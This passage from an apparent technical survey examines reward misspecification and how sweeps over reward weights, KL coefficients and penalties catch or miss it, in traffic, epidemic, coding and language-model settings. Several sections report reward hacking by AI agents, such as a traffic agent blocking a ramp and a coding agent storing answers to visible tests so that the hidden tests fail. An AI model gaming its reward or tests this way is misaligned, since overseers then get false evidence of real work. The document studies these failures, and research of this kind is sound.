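| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
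| Glucose | Treatment cost replaces health risk | Quantity | Yes | No |
| Atari | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Quantity | No | No |

The task metric fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly once agents passed some level of ability. Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the metric, compared with four of the five other errors. This doesn't show that wrong weights are safer in general, because the paper reports no sweep over the weights and so doesn't show how close each wrong value was to a border.

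The paper also doesn't state how many seeds it used per network size, but it lists between 10 and 23 trained policies per case, which can be enough to show a threshold. If only the five largest of ten policies behave badly, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252. With only the two largest it is 1 in 45, and with only the largest it is 1 in 10.

Three of the five harmful cases have since held up on repeated seeds. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained five agents on each proxy and compared them with a base policy (for traffic, a common model of human driving) and with agents trained on the true reward. These are median true rewards:

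| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The smallest drop below the base policy is in the epidemic task, at about 2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. The last row shows that agents can learn all three tasks when the reward is right, so the failures in the middle row come from the proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary network size, so their results don't test the sudden changes.

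### Why stopping the car pays

In the merging-traffic case, cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway, and the proxy rewards average speed. Agents with small policy networks let the self-driving cars merge. Agents with networks above a certain size stop the self-driving cars instead. The cars behind them can't get onto the highway, so traffic already there moves freely and average speed goes up.

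Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer, as some invented figures show. Suppose a car enters a 750-metre stretch of highway every 2.5 seconds, and another arrives on the ramp every 20 seconds. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 15 metres per second and takes 50 seconds. If the first ramp car stops permanently, the highway cars drive at 25 metres per second and take 30 seconds, so 12 of them are on the stretch at any moment. If the ramp has room for two stopped cars, the average speed of the 14 cars is 12 × 25/14, or 21.4 metres per second. After an hour, 180 drivers are stuck on or behind the ramp and have waited half an hour on average. Including their waits, the average commute so far is 227 seconds.

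Suppose the designer sweeps the weight on the other term, the penalty on acceleration. A stopped car doesn't accelerate, and the highway cars no longer have to brake for it, so stopping improves both terms of the proxy. Merging therefore scores worse than stopping at every positive weight the designer could try.

### Errors inside and outside the grid

A sweep can reveal an error like the lane-change one. The right reward has the same terms as the misspecified one, so a wide enough grid includes settings close to it. The metric would be poor at low lane-change penalties and good above some threshold, possibly until the penalty became so large that cars stayed in a blocked lane.

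If the traffic reward used average speed in place of commute time, the metric would be poor at every weight setting. The same would happen if the learner failed under every reward. Ng's helicopter test can distinguish the two cases, with the human-driver model in place of the pilot. If the trained agents earn more than that model under every setting's reward but still do worse on the metric, the reward's terms are suspect.

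If a reward measures the wrong quantity, changing its weights can fix it only if another term already penalises the exploit. A penalty for standing still on the ramp would do this, but adding one changes the reward's terms rather than its weights.

Two errors that Pan and colleagues class as wrong quantities could also be classed as wrong weights. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the added penalty for shooting should have had a weight of zero. A sweep would cover both errors if its grid included these terms, with zero among the values. This is easy for the shooting penalty, which is already in the reward, but a designer who never thought of political cost can't include it in a sweep.

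A wrong scope is harder to detect because the proxy may be accurate within the area it covers. If the agent is rewarded only for speed near the merge, it can move the congestion elsewhere, and no change to the weight on the measured speeds will make the reward include the unmeasured road. The experimenter should break the metric down by place and time to check whether it improves inside the measured area and gets worse outside it.

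All of these checks fail if the metric has the same flaw as the reward. If the metric is average speed, the stopped car scores 21.4 and the merging car scores 15, so the sweep selects the worst behaviour. Even commute time can mislead if the simulator records a commute only when a car arrives, because the average then leaves out the 180 stuck drivers and improves from 50 seconds to 30.

A thorough test can share a flaw with the objective, as a case from software shows. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined a C compiler that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had worked entirely against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed them all. It passed only 83.3 per cent of a separate set of tests, and almost all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs instead of rejecting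 them. The standard suite checks only that correct programs give correct output, so no score on it could have revealed this fault.

### A compromise that no weight selects

A sweep can also fail at every weight even when the reward has the right terms. Suppose an epidemic agent can choose among three policies, each scored on protecting health and on keeping businesses open. A strict lockdown scores (10, 0), no restrictions (0, 10) and moderate restrictions (4, 4). The government wants at least 3 on both, which only moderate restrictions achieve. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, one of the other policies earns more at any positive weights, so the agent never chooses moderate restrictions.

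With a weight of w on health and 1 − w on business, the policies earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the moderate policy is never optimal, like the gentle policy of the vacuum cleaner. On a graph, it lies below the straight line joining the other two. As w passes 0.5, the optimal policy jumps from no restrictions to a strict lockdown. If the moderate policy had scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and be optimal for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

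The metric is zero at every setting here, as it might be if the reward used the wrong quantity, but the agents fail in opposite ways on the two sides of the jump. Scoring a hand-written moderate policy confirms that this is a different error. The policy passes the metric, yet at every weight it earns less reward than one of the extreme policies.

As with the vacuum cleaner, mixing policies changes the averages. If a coin toss at the start of each epidemic decides between lockdown and no restrictions, the average is (5, 5), which is better than the moderate policy on both counts. At w = 0.5, the two extremes and all mixtures of them have the same expected reward, so the reward does not favor an even mixture. Each epidemic also still ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the government would accept neither.

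Replacing the weight with a constraint doesn't necessarily help. If the agent has to average at least 4 on health and otherwise maximise the business score, its best plan is a strict lockdown 40 per cent of the time, which averages 4 on health and 6 on business and again beats the moderate policy. The agent prefers the moderate policy only if the requirement applies to each epidemic separately, for example through a large penalty whenever either score ends below 3. It must then be able to observe the running totals to tell how close it is to the penalty.

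### Settings that are safe only for weak agents

Sweeps usually hold the learner fixed, so they miss reward errors that appear only with a more skilled learner. For the half-trained robot vacuum cleaner, which can't yet drive well at speed, the careful policy is the best choice at every penalty below 1.67. A sweep with this robot would make penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 look acceptable, but a more skilled robot would hit the furniture at all three.

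Pan and colleagues varied agents' ability in four ways: network size, training length, action resolution and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one test, finer control over actions left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave agents better information but also tended to lower the true reward.

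Varying one kind of ability can miss errors that varying another would reveal. The table lists the Atari reward that underweights smooth movement as harmless, but the same paper shows that the task metric falls as agents train longer on that reward. A sweep therefore needs a second axis. Training time usually takes the least extra compute, because the experimenter can score copies of the policy saved during a single run.

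*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses this design. It trained a language model to gain administrator access on Linux machines, using four rewards, and tested the model on new machines every 100 steps. By step 1,000, success on the new machines had fallen from its peak under all four rewards, while success in training stayed high. Because it fell under the reward for success alone, at least part of the decline is overfitting to the training machines. A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered success on the new machines by a further 8 percentage points, both with and without a cost term in the reward. With 100 test runs per score, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors in each comparison and about 2 when the two are combined, before counting variation between training runs.

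Results on model size are mixed. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold, with hacking rates of 48 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65 per cent for one with 14 billion. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the same flawed reward, and only two learned to exploit it, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. When training began with examples that included cheating, most of the larger models learned to exploit the reward, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Prior training also matters, so a designer should repeat at least part of a sweep with the model that will be used.

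*SpecBench* reports the opposite pattern from the traffic study. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features. Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones.

The difference probably comes from how much reward the intended behavior can earn. In the traffic case, stopping the car earns more than any intended way of driving, so a more capable agent ends up using the exploit. In *SpecBench*, a properly built program and a shallow one that handles each feature separately both pass every visible test, so they earn the same reward, and a stronger model is more likely to manage the proper one. Under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, the reward is misspecified in both cases because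 at least one optimal solution is bad.

The visible tests have the wrong scope, and reweighting them wouldn't help, because a program that passes them all gets the maximum score whatever the weights. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 percentage points to 9 for an SQL database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

Longer search did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run on the compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it selected programs by their visible score.

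Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments on speeding up graphics-processor code show a steadier trend. The measure visible to the agents was how fast a piece of code ran in isolation, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained. The share of tasks in which only the visible measure improved rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. This result fits the same explanation, because speed has no maximum at which honest work and an exploit would score the same.

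For language models, an experimenter can vary optimisation strength without training by drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) plots true reward against n. In some cases the true reward fell from the start, while in others it stayed flat or fell over low and middle values of n and then rose suddenly. Testing only two or three values of n is therefore a poor way to predict the rest of the curve.

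### Measuring the error without a grid

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to evaluating a reward by training on it and scoring the resulting policy, because this takes a lot of compute and makes a bad reward hard to distinguish from bad optimisation. They compare reward functions directly instead. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

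An earlier measure called EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two results over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for opposite rewards. EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it can give weight to transitions that never happen. A related measure, DARD, takes the environment's transitions into account.

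STARC distances also treat two rewards as equal if they give every action in every state the same expected reward. As a result, the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance between a proxy and the true reward limits the harm from optimising the proxy. If one policy scores at least as high as another on the proxy, its true return is lower than the other's by at most a constant times the distance times the range of true returns. They also proved a matching lower bound, so if the distance is large, some policy scores at least as high as another on the proxy but much lower on the true reward.

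Unlike a sweep, these guarantees cover every policy, including exploits that today's agents are too weak to find. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards were estimated to be 0.9 apart on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart, although the estimates ranked the tested rewards correctly.

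The main obstacle to measuring a reward's distance from the true reward is that the designer must have the true reward as a formula. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that contain the true reward. A traffic designer who could write commute time as a reward would probably train on it directly. Someone who has only a task metric can still compute the distances between the settings of a sweep, which require no true reward and would show before any training which settings differ only in scale.

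Laidlaw and colleagues need less information. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. *Reward hacking* means that a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy. The correlation breaks down when the agent blocks the ramp, which human drivers rarely do. A high correlation in existing data therefore does not prove that a reward is safe to optimise.

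The definition is also lenient. A traffic agent with a true reward of −2.2 would not count as hacking because it beats the base policy's −2.28, even though agents trained on the true reward reach −0.93.

Its advantage is a guarantee that depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Let G be the gain in proxy return and χ² a measure of the difference between the states and actions the two policies visit. Measuring each reward in units of its own standard deviation under the base policy, the gain in true return is at least

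(G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the true return rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, there is no bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method that penalizes departures from the base policy. In the traffic environment, it raised the median true reward to −1.15, about twice as good as the base policy's. But they tried several weights for the penalty and reported the result for the one with the best true reward, so a designer who wants the same result still has to sweep a weight and score the agents on a trustworthy metric.

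## Language models: sweeping penalties and mixtures of rewards

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise departures from a base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their traffic environment. A language model is a policy that picks the next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In training, the model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores each answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is often a weighted sum, for example

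r = w_acc · accuracy + w_format · format − w_length · length

where the format term is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The base policy π₀ is the model as it was before this training, and a common objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

for prompts x and answers y. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model favours answers that it used to give rarely. A sweep can cover λ, the *KL coefficient*, along with the weights inside r.

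### What the KL coefficient does

This objective has an exact solution, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace back to earlier work:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The optimal model gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

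Doubling every reward weight has the same effect here as halving λ, so the overall size of the weights matters too, unlike in the vacuum cleaner example, where only their ratios mattered. The optimal behaviour also changes gradually with the weights, rather than switching suddenly from one policy to another as the vacuum cleaner's did.

The *strength* of optimisation is 1/λ. A small increase δ in strength changes the probability q(y) of each answer by about δ · q(y) · (r(y) − E[r]). The average of any quantity R therefore changes by about δ times the covariance of R and r among the model's current answers. When R is r itself, the covariance is the variance of r, which is never negative, so the optimal model's average reward cannot fall as λ gets smaller. If the measured average falls in a sweep, the cause is imperfect learning or chance. When R is a task metric, the covariance can have either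 sign, so the metric's average can rise or fall.

### A flawed proxy at different strengths

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case with only five possible answers, small enough to calculate every average exactly:

| Answer | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
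| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |

The proxy scores the three common answers almost correctly and the two rare ones much too high. The next table shows a sweep over the strength. Wahi reports the true reward at the start, at its peak and at strength 20, and the other entries follow from the same formula.

| Strength (1/λ) | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of c | Share of d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
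| 0 | 0.300 | 0.3085 | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.513 | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.697 | 0.636 | 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.785 | 0.666 | 55% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.616 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 20% | 80% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks near strength 6 and then falls. At strength 20, a model optimised for the true reward would score 0.90, so the drop to 0.398 is due to the proxy. Someone who tried only strengths 2 and 4 would see both rewards rise and miss the problem. Choosing strength 6 limits the damage but doesn't fix the proxy, and the model still gives one of the two overrated answers 31 per cent of the time.

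Over the starting model's answers, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.93, so checking the proxy on those answers would not reveal the flaw either. The covariance between the two rewards turns negative only once d and e become common.

Curves of this shape go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how quality can decline while a learned reward model's score keeps rising. The newer *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes steady improvement as well as the immediate declines and late recoveries mentioned earlier. Wahi's second proxy, which gives the worthless but common answer a reward of 0.9, produces an immediate decline. The true reward falls from 0.3085 to 0.256 at strength 2 and 0.095 at strength 20. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino allow negative strengths for badly misaligned rewards, and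 for Wahi's proxy a strength of −2 would raise the true reward to 0.364.

An experimenter can estimate the early part of such a curve before any training by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring each one independently, and weighting it by exp(r/λ) for each λ of interest. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino use a similar calculation to fit the weights of several models and rewards on a small set of prompts. The estimate becomes unreliable at high strength, where rare answers matter most. In Wahi's example, 100 samples would miss answer e 61 per cent of the time.

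Keeping the sample with the highest proxy reward out of n gives a similar curve. In Wahi's example, the true reward peaks at 0.680. The same formula gives this peak at n = 8 and a true reward of 0.29 at n = 100, slightly worse than a single sample.

### How normalization changes the weights

Many recent projects train with *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

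A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the right format earns 0.1, and each group has four answers. Half of them have the right format. These two groups are invented:

| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two wrong | 1.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| All wrong | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

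In the first group, the right format raises a response's advantage by 0.20. In the second, it raises it by 2, because only format varies. Cutting the format weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would leave the second group's advantages unchanged. A sweep of the format weight may therefore show no effect on prompts that the model always gets wrong, even though format is all the model is learning there.

The effective weight of a reward term is its written weight divided by the standard deviation of the group's total reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this division preserves the ratios between weights within a group, but that rewards on a large scale can dominate the standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the advantages, so if the KL penalty is a separate term outside the normalized reward, doing so no longer acts like a smaller λ.

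*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group, then applies the weights and rescales the result across the batch. In the all-wrong group, format would then contribute ±0.1 instead of ±1 before the rescaling. The paper's argument for the change starts with groups of two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, where GRPO gives an answer that beats the other on both rewards the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers whose weighted sums are equal. This is a fault only if the designer cares about more than the weighted sum, which by definition treats such answers as equally good.

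Some evidence suggests that separate normalization helps. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a model on two rewards, one for agreement among its answers and one for its own certainty. When the rewards were combined before normalization, the certainty reward dominated the learning signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. In GDPO's experiments, the correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps of ordinary GRPO.

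But normalizing each reward separately also changes the weights. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.33, and dividing by it multiplies the written weight on accuracy by 3.0. If four in eight are correct, the weight is multiplied by 2.0. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore calls the method a form of implicit weighting.

The effective weights also change during training. In *SAW* (2026), which gave all rewards equal weight on a tool-use task, correctness levelled off early while format kept changing. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes the opposite order, and argues that a format reward that levels off early dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. But this dilution is possible only while some answers still have the wrong format, because a reward that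 is the same for the whole group cancels when the mean is subtracted. Recording each reward's standard deviation within groups would show which rewards still affect the model.

### Penalties and their side effects

A length penalty is meant to shorten a model's reasoning without making its answers less accurate. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several forms of penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by over 56 per cent on average. A fixed penalty for each step severely lowered accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, probably because those problems need long reasoning. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave the same average accuracy as the paper's own method, 53.4 per cent, but used 4,676 tokens per answer, while the paper's method used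 3,486. Sweeping the weight of only one of these penalties would not have revealed how they differ. A sweep should also report accuracy separately for hard and easy problems, since the damage may be confined to the hard ones.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, measured both the error that a penalty targets and the error it may cause. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to reason about a group conversation and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13 per cent of the decision points in the data. Their basic reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. In a further run, they subtracted 0.5 when the model stayed silent but should have spoken. Together, the two rewards make a small sweep of the penalty for a miss:

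| Penalty for a miss | Missed moments to speak | Wrong interruptions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 23% | 0.536 |
| 0 | 40% | 33% | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 79% | 0.261 |

(Macro-F1 gives the two decisions equal importance, although silence is right far more often.)

The penalty reduced misses, but the model interrupted in most cases where it should have stayed silent. Mendi and Bent present this single run as evidence that a penalty can reduce misses while the model keeps reasoning, and they regard a better balance as a matter of tuning.

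A calculation from their error rates suggests checking the training first. If the model assigns probability p to speaking being right, speaking has an expected reward of p and silence has an expected reward of 1 − 1.5p. Speaking is then the better choice when p is above 0.4, compared with 0.5 without the penalty, which is a modest shift for such a large change in behaviour.

Cross-evaluation supports the same conclusion. On a mix of conversations where speaking is right 13 per cent of the time, the model trained with the penalty earns 0.28 per decision under its own reward. The model trained without it earns 0.64 under the same reward, so on this mix the penalised run failed to learn. A different mix in training could explain the result, but speaking would have to be right more than about 56 per cent of the time for the penalised model to earn more.

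The reward is also flawed, because a model that never speaks would receive 0.81, more than either trained model, despite being useless in a conversation. Tuning the penalty to maximize average reward would therefore be a mistake.

### Differences between settings and between runs

Mendi and Bent's main comparison concerned a different weight. They wanted the model's written reasoning to influence its decision, so they added a bonus of 0.3 to the reward for a correct decision whenever cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision. To test the result, they measured how often the decision changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, then subtracted how often it changed when the first half of the reasoning stayed in place. A larger difference means the content of the reasoning matters more.

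| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Accuracy and bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The effect under the accuracy reward changes sign between seeds. Mendi and Bent found all six results, including the negative one, statistically significant when they tested across evaluation examples. But a comparison of rewards has to treat each training run, rather than each example, as one observation. The two averages differ by 0.056, which is about one standard error. With a single run of each reward, an experimenter could have found anything from a gain of 0.18 to a loss of 0.047.

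The untrained model had a gap of +0.126, larger than any of the six. The bonus may measure the wrong quantity, since filler changed this model's decisions more often than cutting the reasoning in half did (40 per cent against 28 per cent). Mendi and Bent conclude that much of the effect of cutting comes from disturbing the format, so a model can earn the bonus without relying more on the content of the reasoning.

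GRPO also gave the model little to learn from. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the answers earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero whatever the weights. Larger groups, more random sampling and longer training reduced this share to about 3 in 16, but macro-F1 levelled off in the same range.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, swept more weights, though the reward was only one part of their system. OpenJarvis is an AI assistant that runs on a user's own computer. A larger cloud model proposes changes to its prompts, tools, software and language model, and the system keeps those that pass a test. The reward matters only when a change involves training the language model. It combines accuracy with penalties for energy, delay and cost. On a set of programming problems, the default weights gave 83.0 per cent accuracy, and the other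 nine settings gave these results:

| Weight changed (default) | New values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5) | 0.3; 0.7 | 80.7%; 84.1% |
| Energy (0.1) | 0; 0.3 | 82.4%; 81.8% |
| Delay (0.1) | 0; 0.3 | 83.6%; 80.9% |
| Cost (0.3) | 0.1; 0.5 | 82.7%; 82.2% |
| Accuracy 1, all others 0 | – | 85.4% |

Without the search, the model solved 48.5 per cent of the problems, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues are right that their overall gain doesn't depend on precise weights. But the differences in accuracy between the weight settings could be due to chance. When they repeated the search at the default weights with three seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If each entry in the table comes from one search, ten equally good settings would typically span about 5.5 points by chance, and these span 4.7. The sweep also reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether heavier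 penalties saved energy, time or money.

### Short runs and full training

Training a language model is expensive, so researchers often test settings on short runs. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for a model that answers questions about images. The tests varied settings of the learning algorithm, not the reward weights, but the results show how noisy such tests can be. All 14 runs started from the same late stage of training and continued for 40 steps. Three runs repeated the default with different seeds, and the other eleven changed one setting each.

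On 262 maths questions, the three repeats of the default setting scored 74.43, 76.72 and 78.63 per cent, a spread of 11 questions. The last was the best score of all 14 runs, so no change to the settings produced a clear improvement. This doesn't show that the default is best, because one of its three repeats would come first 21 per cent of the time even if all the settings were equally good.

Training reward was no better as a guide. Its correlation with the maths score across the 14 runs was 0.01 (calculated from the published values). Chen and colleagues treat the sweep as a check on stability and did not use it to choose settings.

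The full training runs also include two of the changes. Removing the first half of the method lowered accuracy after full training by 4.4 to 6.1 points on three benchmarks, and the short run without it had the lowest maths score of the 14. Removing the second half lowered accuracy after full training by 3.0 to 3.8 points, but the short run without it had the second-highest training reward and a maths score within the range of the repeats. The short sweep gave some sign of the larger loss but none of the smaller one, although the benchmarks differed.

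Some settings can't take full effect in a short run. Chen and colleagues tried introducing part of the method gradually over 50 or 100 steps, but the runs ended after 40. Reward weights can have the same problem. Suppose d and e in Wahi's example are long, padded answers, and the designer subtracts a length penalty from their proxy rewards. The table shows the true reward. Low strength represents a short run, in which the model has changed little.

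| Length penalty | Strength 2 | Strength 6 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.513 | 0.666 | 0.398 |
| 0.1 | 0.516 | 0.718 | 0.676 |
| 0.2 | 0.519 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| 0.4 | 0.524 | 0.791 | 0.898 |

The penalty appears not to matter at strength 2, but at strength 20 it raises the result from 0.398 to 0.898. It works this well only because the best answer, c, is short. If c were also long, a penalty of 0.4 would give just 0.449 at strength 20.

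Short sweeps are therefore most useful for eliminating settings that fail quickly, such as a penalty so heavy that the model stops reasoning. They can't show that the remaining settings are safe. A sweep that stopped at 40 steps would have missed the decline that GDPO reports after about 400. A designer who can do only a few full runs should include the lightest and heaviest penalties still under consideration and score copies of the model saved during each run.

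## How designers choose reward weights: thirty experts, driving research and Gran Turismo

Few designers plan a sweep. Most write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers also gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward, to find out how good such rewards are.

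The participants, 17 of them doctoral students, came from four US research universities and had worked with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food in one corner and water in another, and thought aloud while working. The first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 one. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All but one rewarded something besides the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

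Booth and colleagues checked the final rewards by value iteration, using each participant's own discount factor. They called a reward valid in a layout if an agent following its policy ate as often as one following the policy computed from the task metric. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 per cent) were valid. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47 per cent) were valid, and the other 16 were misspecified, not just hard to learn from.

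### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

The main cause was that 25 of the 30 participants rated how good it is to be in each state and used the ratings as rewards. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. This participant chose the rewards [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

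The ratings are sensible for single moments, but the agent maximises their sum. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that staying at the water can earn more than going to eat. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step. If it instead walks to the food, eats until thirst returns and walks back, turning round early if it gets thirsty on the way, it loses 1 on each thirsty step back and averages −0.08 per step over the cycle.

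Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. By the same calculation, drinking earns 0.5 per step, while the cycle earns 0.62 with the food three steps away and 0.39 with the food nine steps away. This participant also said during the session that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it rather than look for food. Nine of the 30 participants made a similar comment.

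The optimal policy in this task depends on the gaps between the four numbers, not on their signs. Subtracting 0.5 from all four would make that reward zero without changing the optimal policy. In the first reward, lowering 0.3 to −1 would give it the same optimal policy as the task metric. A sweep over that one number would have found the change from drinking to eating.

### Did the experts keep their best reward?

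Booth and colleagues also compared each final reward with the ones its designer had discarded. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, they trained ten agents per reward with each of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a final reward as overfit if a discarded one beat it by at least 20,000 meals over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, with any of the three algorithms. By this definition, 15 of the 22 final rewards (68 per cent) were overfit.

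One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], so the two rewards differ mainly in scale. The submitted reward's much lower score is probably due to a learning failure caused by its larger reward values.

The count of 15 may overstate overfitting. The paper's formal definition requires the final reward to have done better in the participant's own set-up, but the test doesn't, so it also counts people who picked a worse reward after a few noisy runs. The threshold is also low compared with the noise. In an extreme case from the computational study, one DDQN average fell by about 93,000 on fresh seeds.

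### Nineteen papers on driving

Published rewards have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 papers that train driving agents and examines ten of them in depth, mostly with their authors' help. It proposes eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Finding |
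|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping without a guarantee that it is safe? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping; of the eight examined closely, none separated it from the true reward |
| Do people and the reward rank two trajectories differently? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Does the reward accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Does bad behaviour earn more? | No catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of speed |
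| Is an outcome missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does the reward count an outcome twice? | No count; a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty would overlap |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Is the description incomplete? | Only 1 of 10 papers fully gave the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step |

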